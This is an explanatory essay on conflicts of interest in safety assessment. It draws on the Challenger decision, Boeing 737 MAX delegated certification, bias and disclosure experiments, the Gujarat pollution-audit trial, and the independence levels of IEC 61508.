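Before a normal launch, Thiokol had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready. Boisjoly testified that on this evening the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not safe to launch. Lund gave the same explanation for changing his mind. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he told the commission, and they couldn't prove absolutely that the motor wouldn't work. He said he should have noticed that the roles had switched, but did not realise it until days later.

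The engineers could hardly have met this standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals did not fail on the day. A proof that they would all fail in the cold would have been wrong, even though the danger was real.

Under the usual standard, a lack of evidence would have been a reason to wait. While the private discussion went on in Utah, McDonald made a similar argument to the NASA managers in Florida. He understood that the makers had qualified the motor only for temperatures from 40°F to 90°F, so he could see why NASA might dispute the 53-degree limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40. Mulloy answered that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would stay warm for hours in any cold. He also said he wouldn't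 want to be the one explaining the launch to a board of inquiry if something went wrong. In the model's terms, he was thinking about q and L.

#### Who made the decision

The people with formal authority over the launch never heard the argument. Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, treated it as a matter for their own level. At about 11:30 p.m. they telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and told him that bad weather might delay the ships that recovered the boosters, but they didn't mention the seals. Donald Kutyna, a general on the commission, later told Mulloy that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and Thomas said that he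 would not have launched if he had.

A warning about the seals had stopped at Mulloy's level before. After a seal failed in 1985, he placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich and Moore didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy could therefore set and lift a safety limit while also being responsible for the schedule.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The evidence for that motive is less direct than the evidence for the reversed burden of proof, on which the engineer who lost the argument and the executive who overruled him agree. Nobody described a threat to fire anyone or cancel a contract. Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and both he and Lund remembered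 a calm discussion of engineering facts, though they had good reason to remember it that way. Boisjoly felt that management was under great pressure, but he was judging by the tone of the call.

The objectors had found and reported the fault even though they worked for the company that had made the boosters. An outside assessor could have faced the same demand to prove that the launch would fail, and might have given in sooner because they would have known the joint less well than Boisjoly did.

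### How Boeing's employees make findings for the regulator

American aviation relies on company employees more formally. An aircraft maker has to show that a new design meets the rules, and the national regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has to find that it does. The FAA delegates these findings to some of the maker's own employees, so an engineer on Boeing's payroll may approve Boeing's test results as the FAA's representative.

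The FAA has delegated work for more than fifty years. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Organization Designation Authorization, a programme that began in 2005 and was in full operation by 2009, let large companies such as Boeing appoint and manage their own delegated staff, with little involvement from the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees. Its managers and advisers now stood between them and the FAA's experts, partly to reduce the number of questions that reached the agency.

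One engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that the incentives had changed. Under the old system, engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. In Koopman's example, the threat of dismissal pushes the assessor towards signing, but here it discouraged engineers from signing what the FAA would reject. The threat was probably weaker in practice, as the FAA rarely removed anyone, and one case took more than three years.

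#### The case for delegation

Delegation has advantages, and aviation regulators around the world use it. Aircraft have become so complex that the people who know a system best often work for the company that designed it. A regulator that refused their help would need to hire equally good engineers and keep their knowledge up to date without letting them work on new designs. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. If it had taken back the work delegated to 1,500 Boeing employees, each engineer would have had to do the work of more than 60 people.

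The FAA intended to delegate familiar and low-risk designs so that its own experts could concentrate on new and dangerous ones. It could also cite a very good safety record, with one passenger death on American airlines from 2010 to 2018. That record makes it hard to argue that delegation led quickly to disaster, though it doesn't show that delegation made flying safer, since many other things improved over the same decades. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

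In 2017, the month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing the agency's staff argued that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company with a lot of money at stake will always make correct findings about itself. They also doubted that later audits would catch mistakes in time, because the aircraft would already be carrying passengers.

#### The 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, wrongly pushed the nose down.

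The FAA had planned to keep most of the certification work for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). These included safety documents about MCAS that the FAA had at first kept for its own review, although the FAA was supposed to review new and critical features like MCAS itself.

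The committee found several cases in which Boeing's delegated employees knew something important that the FAA did not. In 2013 one of them approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because Boeing feared that a "new function" would mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with MCAS, another asked what would happen if it activated repeatedly. Boeing made small changes and decided no requirement had been broken, and the FAA never heard about the question. Several delegated employees also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. They didn't tell the FAA, because no rule said they had to.

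These cases partly support delegation, because the company's engineers noticed some of the danger, which an FAA engineer with less knowledge of the design might have missed. But their concerns stayed inside the company. A reporting line can keep bad news from the people who need it even if nobody orders it withheld. The committee does not show that anyone threatened the engineers in these cases. Sometimes a colleague explained the concern away, and nobody had an easy way to take it to the regulator.

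Better evidence of pressure comes from Boeing's November 2016 survey of its delegated employees, which a whistleblower gave to the committee. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39% reported undue pressure, and four in five of that group had met it more than once. About 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule, and the confusion of being both a technical expert for Boeing and a representative of the FAA.

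The committee says in one place that the 39% had experienced undue pressure and in another that they perceived "potential" undue pressure, which is a weaker claim. Only about a third of the delegated staff responded, but that still means about 200 people who made safety findings for the government reported pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure, but that figure doesn't show whether they felt safe reporting it.

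Pressure from Boeing also reached the FAA's own staff, even though Boeing did not employ them. The committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification branch thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee wrote that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. Still, taking work back from Boeing would help only if the FAA's managers were willing to support engineers who raised objections.

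### What changed after the crashes

The FAA told Boeing in June 2019 and March 2020 that it was investigating possible violations in the delegation programme, according to a letter from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Bloomberg reported that the possible violations concerned undue pressure. At the end of 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act kept delegation but strengthened the FAA's oversight of it and put the agency in charge of the delegated employees, according to hearing remarks published by the Office of Senator Cantwell (2024). It also required the FAA to make aircraft makers have a safety management system, which is a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. The system had to include a code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority. The Act also required an outside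 review of how well companies such as Boeing were handling their delegated powers.

The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, released in February 2024, found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegated staff in a way that left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first. Some delegated employees told the panel that after they raised concerns, their managers had treated them differently or given them assignments they hadn't requested. The panel, which included experts from NASA, the FAA and industry, started work in March 2023, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews.

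After the reorganisation, some engineers still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with their new ones. Boeing also let an engineer's company supervisor, who had power over the engineer's pay and career, take part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. When the panel asked for figures showing whether the reforms were working, Boeing did not provide any.

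The panel also looked at executive pay. Product safety made up about 4% of Boeing's annual incentive award for 2022, so a manager could do badly on safety and lose very little of the bonus if the other measures went well. The award was only one part of executive pay, and the panel noted that the formula might have changed for 2023.

Protecting the delegated staff had also made some employees reluctant to discuss the rules with them, because a heated technical argument could look like interference. If engineers stop arguing with the person who makes the finding, that person may learn less about the design. The panel recommended making clear that delegated staff can mentor colleagues without giving up their independence. It also heard of FAA managers who had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegated employee and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either.

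In September 2024, the FAA issued a short statement, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, agreeing with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing alone. The agency had already cut Boeing's deadline for producing a plan from six months to 90 days.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations, most of them in manufacturing. One finding closely resembled Koopman's example. The agency said that, to meet the company's delivery schedule, a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with FAA-delegated authority to sign off a 737 MAX that the colleague had decided did not meet the standards. Two weeks later the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. It had stopped the company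 from issuing them for new 737 MAXs in 2019 and for 787s in 2022.

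## What changes when the assessed company chooses and pays the assessor

An outside firm escapes most of the pressures that Boeing's delegated engineers reported. The robotaxi company's head of engineering can't dismiss the firm's staff or write their appraisals. But the company chose the firm, pays it and can hire a different one next year. If the firm refuses to approve the braking software, it may lose the client, and other clients may hear that it is hard to please. An outside evaluator paid by the AI developer whose model it tests has the same problem.

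The model of the decision to sign applies to a firm as well as to an employee. Suppose the firm makes a profit of $20,000 on each assessment and expects five more from a satisfied client. Refusing to sign then costs it $100,000 (k). If it signs for an unsafe car, there is a 10% chance (q) that an accident exposes the mistake and costs the firm $2 million (L), so signing for an unsafe car costs it $200,000 on average. A firm that cares only about money will sign unless it thinks the car is more than 50% likely to be unsafe.

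A firm that makes this calculation is lenient on purpose. But an assessor may also sincerely underestimate the danger because the client wants a favorable assessment. Heavier penalties can discourage deliberate leniency, but they do much less about a bias that assessors don't notice, because people who trust their own judgment see no reason to correct it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

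### Bias from working for one side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five problems that the accounting rules did not clearly resolve. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The auditors approved the company's accounts 29% of the time if they worked for the company and 21% if they worked for the investor. Their own valuations were also more favorable to the company if they worked for it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

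The effect was modest, at eight percentage points, but it appeared even though the auditors had no real client and nothing to gain from either answer. They also had reasons to be careful. The title on their consent form was "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a scandal.

A second experiment tested whether people could drop a bias when they were paid to. The researchers put 112 members of the public into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a company. The agents first advised their clients on the price. Each agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it came close to the $14 million set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Buyers' agents valued the company at $9.8 million on average and sellers'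 agents at $17.6 million.

The agents knew that their role had influenced them but not how much. On average, the buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. They could also bet on their own accuracy, and those who bet were no closer to the right answer than those who didn't.

Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the prospect of further business from the client. These differences in pay had no detectable effect on the private valuations. That is weak evidence that loyalty would matter more than money to a firm that could lose a contract worth millions, because the experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of side and pay scheme, and the further business was worth at most $10. But agents on a fixed fee also favoured their own side, which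 suggests that a fixed fee may not make an assessor neutral.

In a third experiment, every agent received the same fixed fee, and some chatted with their clients for a few minutes before starting work. The sellers' agents again gave higher valuations, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased than the rest, but the difference was not significant and could easily have been chance.

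The agents in both experiments had openly taken a side before they tried to be neutral, whereas a safety assessor is supposed to be neutral from the start. The results therefore apply best to a firm that first helps a company argue that its car is safe and then assesses the argument.

Forensic experts are closer to assessors, because their professional codes require them to be objective whoever hires them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge how dangerous certain sex offenders were. All worked from the same files, but the researchers led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. They made this believable by offering experts a free two-day workshop in return for paid consulting work, according to the Association for Psychological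 Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who thought they were working for the defense, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. Daniel Murrie remarked in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun". The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the difference between the two groups was much larger on the more subjective of the two scoring systems. A firm that assesses the robotaxi would probably show less bias in counting failed track tests than in deciding whether the company has done enough testing.

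In these experiments, the researchers decided who worked for whom, but a real company can also look for a firm whose honest opinions already suit it.

### Why disclosing the conflict may not cure it

People with conflicts of interest are often required to disclose them. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found that virtually every policy on such conflicts includes disclosure. In theory, the reader of an assessment can then take the assessor's interest into account.

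Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in an experiment published in 2005, which Cain describes in detail in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked 147 students to play either an estimator, who guessed the value of the coins in a jar, or an adviser. Advisers could examine each of the six jars closely, while estimators saw each one for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators saw a note in large type disclosing this conflict of interest.

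| Average, with jars worth $18.16 | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more when they knew the estimator had seen a warning. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset the exaggeration, so their errors grew. The fall in their earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

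Cain suggests two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may expect the listener to discount what they say and raise the number to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators, meanwhile, have trouble ignoring a number once they have heard it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore gave 112 students a figure for the population of the United States that was 50% too high or too low. The students' answers shifted towards the figure, and warning them that it came from somebody trying to mislead them made no significant difference.

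One flaw in the coin experiment was that people tend to underestimate coins in jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses. They had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser throughout, so they could learn whether to distrust that adviser. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

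Later evidence is mixed. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, ran further experiments on both explanations for the exaggeration and again found that disclosure can backfire. By 2020 other laboratory experiments had found that disclosure helped, for instance when advisers faced sanctions or estimators got feedback. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that such experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The objection is reasonable, though Cain was defending his own earlier results.

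A reader of the robotaxi's assessment would find it even harder to adjust for a conflict of interest than the estimators did. The estimators could subtract a few dollars from the adviser's number, but there is no obvious way to discount a finding of "acceptably safe". Disclosure would be more useful to a regulator that could reject the assessor or pay for a second opinion.

### The Gujarat experiment

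The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the client chooses and pays the assessor comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's most polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

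*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the old system's safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile mill would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

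#### The design

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules. The other half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
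- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

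Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

#### The effect on reports

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, while the engineers found only 19% there. A reading just below the limit takes no effort to invent and attracts less attention than a very low one. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit.

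The new rules cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Not all of the improvement, therefore, came from better auditors joining the scheme. The difference also suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate, since a firm that was honestly mistaken about pollution would probably have made the same mistakes at both kinds of plant.

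#### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

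The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, but often not enough to comply, probably because plants feared an honest report only if the regulator was likely to act on it, and it was much less likely to act on small violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

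#### Which of the four changes worked

Plants were assigned to the new rules at random, so the improvement can be attributed to the package as a whole. Every plant in the new system got all the parts of the package, so their separate effects can't be measured. Duflo and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test each part separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much honesty would improve if a central pool paid the auditors and nothing else changed.

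Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, and didn't jump at the other plants. This is some evidence that the bonuses had an effect, but the comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers had also just used the bonus formula to show auditors how accurate their first-year readings had been, which may have made the auditors more careful. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped. Late in the experiment, auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if the engineers had recently checked their work there.

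The researchers argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, repeat measurements would do little to stop auditors profiting from a reputation for leniency. If nobody checked the readings, a well-paid auditor could keep the money and invent the numbers, or take a bribe. A low fixed fee would not cover the cost of the measurements. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

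The package cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively valued the cleaner air and water at $7,300. Safety assessment would be harder to reform in the same way because two honest assessors may disagree about whether a hazard analysis is complete, whereas an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again. Paying assessors to agree could teach them to guess each other's opinion.

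### Whether reputation keeps paid assessors honest

A paid assessor might reply that its reputation is its most valuable asset, because nobody would buy its approval if the public learned that it had approved an unsafe robotaxi. In the model, reputation is a large part of L, the loss that follows from a bad approval.

Even Gujarat offers some support for this. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had chosen for themselves. Fifteen underreported pollution on average, seven by a statistically significant amount, but the most accurate were close to the truth and still found clients. More accurate firms also seemed to earn more. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter in accuracy was associated with a 12% higher fee, though with so few firms this could be chance.

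Plants with more accurate auditors also received about 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers think that relatively clean plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide. Reputation supported a few honest audit firms, but dirty plants could hire others, and most audits understated the pollution.

An assessor's reputation for honesty is valuable only if the company hiring it wants an honest assessment. A robotaxi company that is confident in its brakes may pay extra for a strict assessor because the regulator or an insurer will trust the result. A company with doubts will prefer an assessor known for approving its clients' systems, even though it may need a strict assessment most.

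Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance, a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, which judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. The rated companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. A market with a few large firms may not prevent biased assessments, even though each firm has more to lose from a damaged reputation. Arthur Andersen, one of the largest auditors in the world, failed to correct or expose hundreds of millions of dollars in overstated profits at Enron, an American energy company, and the scandal destroyed Andersen's reputation only after the harm was done.

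Reputation may work even less well for safety, because accidents are rare. A lenient assessor could approve ten unsafe systems and see none of them crash for years. In Gujarat, by contrast, repeat measurements could expose a false report within weeks, without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

### Selling preparation and assessment together

Many firms that assess safety also sell advice. A robotaxi company might hire a firm to help write its safety case and then ask the same firm whether the safety case is good enough. Koopman says outside consultants can help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but that they lose their independence if the same team does both.

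Such a team is assessing its own work. It has also already taken its client's side, like the agents who advised buyers or sellers before they tried to value a company neutrally. And if it finds a serious fault, it has to tell the client that the safety case it paid for was poor.

An assessor can earn more from advising a client than from assessing it. Suppose the firm in the model also makes $60,000 a year by advising the robotaxi company. Refusing to sign would then risk $400,000, which is five years of income from both jobs. That is more than the $200,000 the firm expects to lose by approving a car that is certainly unsafe, so a firm that cares only about money will sign regardless of the evidence. The client can apply this pressure without dismissing the assessor, by taking only its advisory work elsewhere, which outsiders are less likely to notice.

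By 2000, according to Cain, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing. In Gujarat, 44% of the plants that chose their own auditors also hired an environmental consultant in 2010, and paid about 34,000 rupees on average for the consulting, compared with 23,000 for an audit. Auditors often did this consulting work themselves. Their audit reports also had to recommend ways to control pollution, so advising the plants they were judging was part of their official role.

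If one firm used separate teams to write and assess the safety case, the assessors would not be reviewing their own work. The firm could still lose the client's advisory fees, though. Hiring a separate firm for each job removes both problems, but the assessor still wants to be hired for next year's assessment.

### Comparing the remedies

Each of the usual remedies removes a different part of the assessor's dependence on the client.

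| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Most of the future income from one client | The value of being known as lenient |
| Separate firms for advice and assessment | Advisory income from the client, and assessment of one's own work | The client's choice of assessor |
| Pooled funding | The client's power to withhold or bargain over the fee | The client's power to pick someone lenient, if it still chooses |
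| Assignment by a regulator | The client's power to choose or replace the assessor | Bribery, and any wish of the regulator for a yes |
| Accreditation | Unqualified firms, and known cheats if the accreditor acts | The client's choice among accredited firms |

Rotation has a large effect in the model. If the firm can expect only one more assessment from the client instead of five, refusing costs it $20,000, and it refuses once the car is more than 10% likely to be unsafe. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and false reports were common. An auditor who had to leave one plant would still want other plants to think of it as easy to deal with. Rotation also forces a new firm to learn the system from scratch. Three former heads of the American financial regulator argued for compulsory rotation of company auditors after Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 didn't include it, but did restrict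 the other services that auditors can sell to their clients.

Assignment and pooled funding work best together. If the company doesn't choose the assessor and can't change the fee, the assessor loses almost no future business by refusing approval. But fear of blame could then lead the assessor to reject a car that is safe enough. Rewarding accuracy would help prevent this, while rewarding the number of faults found could make it worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time in complex fields where they need time to learn the client's business.

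The value of accreditation depends on what the accreditor checks. Koopman explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and similar products, asks assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and, for life-critical systems, requires an external body to accredit their independence. This goes further than Gujarat's accreditation, which checked qualifications. But if assessors choose and pay their accreditor, the accreditor has the same conflict of interest as an assessor chosen and paid by the company it assesses.

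None of these remedies directly removes a sincere wish to please the client. Assignment may weaken it, since an assessor sent by the regulator may think of the regulator as the client. The experiments with forensic experts and company valuations suggest that people favour whoever they believe they are working for. This is a reason for the regulator to send the assignment letter itself, although nobody in Gujarat tested whether that matters.

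#### What India did next

Gujarat's regulator adopted a version of the new system. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the revised scheme of January 2015 provided for random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecking by academic experts. The results some years later were less encouraging. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, reviewed audit reports on 26 plants from 2017 to 2019. Some of the air measurements did not match the regulator's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Such mismatches should be investigated during rechecking, although they don't prove that the auditors lied, since pollution varies from day to day. Only six reports calculated the total amount of pollution, five of them incorrectly, and the regulator had not asked the auditors about the missing figures. The regulator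 was also short of staff, having lost 223 posts in 2018 while its workload grew.

In 2025 India's national government introduced environmental auditors across the country. According to TaxTMI, a legal information site, the rules provide for auditors to be assigned at random and bar those who have financial ties to a company or have sold it other services. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors themselves to check their own compliance. The rules leave payment to later guidelines.

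Odisha had already gone further on payment. In a 2017 order, the Odisha State Pollution Control Board said it would pick auditors at random from its own panel and pay them itself. In return, it exempted plants in a middle category of polluters from routine inspections if they submitted a yearly audit. The plants could no longer choose a lenient auditor, but the board gave up a regular chance to check whether the auditors were telling the truth.

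## The degrees of independence that safety standards require

Safety standards usually require more independence from an assessor as the possible harm grows. The assessor of a machine that could bruise somebody may be a colleague at the next desk, but a machine that could kill hundreds of people needs an assessor from a separate organisation. Most standards define independence by the assessor's place in the organisation chart, so an assessor can meet the requirement and still be under pressure.

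### The four levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, and many industries have based their own standards on it. The edition in force is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). The standard grades each safety function, such as shutting a valve or stopping a vehicle, by safety integrity level (SIL). A function that acts only rarely must fail dangerously less than one time in ten at SIL 1, and less than one time in 10,000 at SIL 4.

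Clause 8 of the standard's first part requires a functional safety assessment, which is a judgment of how safe these functions make the system. It also sets a minimum level of independence for the assessor. The table below summarises the 2010 levels as explained by Yokogawa, which sells such assessments, on its page *Functional Safety Assessments*.

| Highest SIL in the system | Minimum level of independence | Preferred level, if higher |
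|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| 4 | Independent organisation | |

*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), American guidance that draws heavily on IEC 61508, defines three levels of independence. An independent person takes no part in the activities of the phase being assessed and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities. An independent organisation, which Sammarco and Fries call a "third party", has separate management and other resources.

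An independent person can therefore be very close to the work. A robotaxi engineer who wrote only the parking software could assess a colleague's braking software, even if both report to the same manager. The definition also refers to a specific phase, so an engineer who wrote the hazard analysis might count as independent for an assessment of the software based on it. Britain's nuclear regulator is stricter and expects an independent person to have had no earlier part in the ideas under review.

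#### What moves a project up a level

At SIL 2 and SIL 3 the company has to choose between two levels. A draft of the standard's first edition, IEC (1997), lists five things that favour the higher one:

- little experience with similar designs
- a more complex design
- a more novel design
- more novel technology
- few standardised design features

Once these factors make the higher level appropriate, the draft treats the lower level as insufficient, so "preferred" is slightly too weak. Where no industry standard determines the level, the company should write down the reasons for its choice.

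All five factors apply to a robotaxi. If its braking were SIL 3, the assessor would have to come from an independent organisation, not just an independent department. But the company decides how novel its design is, and it may save money and time by calling the design familiar. Boeing had a similar incentive to play down how new MCAS was.

#### Assessment before there is a SIL

Engineers assign a SIL only after they have analysed the hazards, so the SIL can't determine who should assess that analysis. The 1997 draft therefore has a second table, based on how much harm a failure could do, for the early phases of a project and for later ones such as operation and modification. An independent person is enough if the worst result is a minor injury. If one person could die, the choice is between an independent person and an independent department, and if several could die, between an independent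 department and an independent organisation. If a failure could kill very many people, the assessor must come from an independent organisation. The 2010 edition also has separate tables for these phases.

Early assessment matters because a perfectly built system can still follow a bad specification. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from an industry group called the 61508 Association, cites a British study that traced almost half of serious incidents to specification errors. The guidance also reports that plant operators quite often plan only one assessment, just before start-up. By then, an assessor who thinks the specification is wrong has to ask for a finished system to be redesigned, and the pressure to accept it is highest.

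Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) describes how companies often find out late in a project that an assessor who was acceptable at SIL 2 isn't independent enough for SIL 3. By then, the assessor may be working inside the project team. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has an interest in warning about this, but the table supports the warning.

#### How the rule has changed

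The first edition (1998) was less firm than the 2010 edition. The 1997 draft "highly recommended" each level of independence, and a company that used a lower one was supposed to explain why. Yokogawa's version of the 2010 table uses "minimum required" and "insufficient" instead. The order of the levels is the same in both.

The mining guidance reflects the standard less reliably. Sammarco and Fries adapted their table from the first edition, but it stops at SIL 3 and omits the marks showing that readers should choose between two levels. The table therefore lists both a department and a third party as highly recommended at SIL 3, and a mining company could easily conclude that a department is always enough. The guidance does usefully recommend follow-up assessments every six or twelve months for more dangerous equipment, with the same degree of independence as the first. Otherwise, a company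 could hire a strict outsider for the launch and let a colleague approve every later change.

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third edition of IEC 61508. Voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to the status page for IEC (2026). A draft, IEC (2025), sets minimum levels of independence in separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. The 1997 draft left the independence of verification to each industry. If the final edition keeps the new tables, companies will have to consider who runs the track tests as well as who judges the results.

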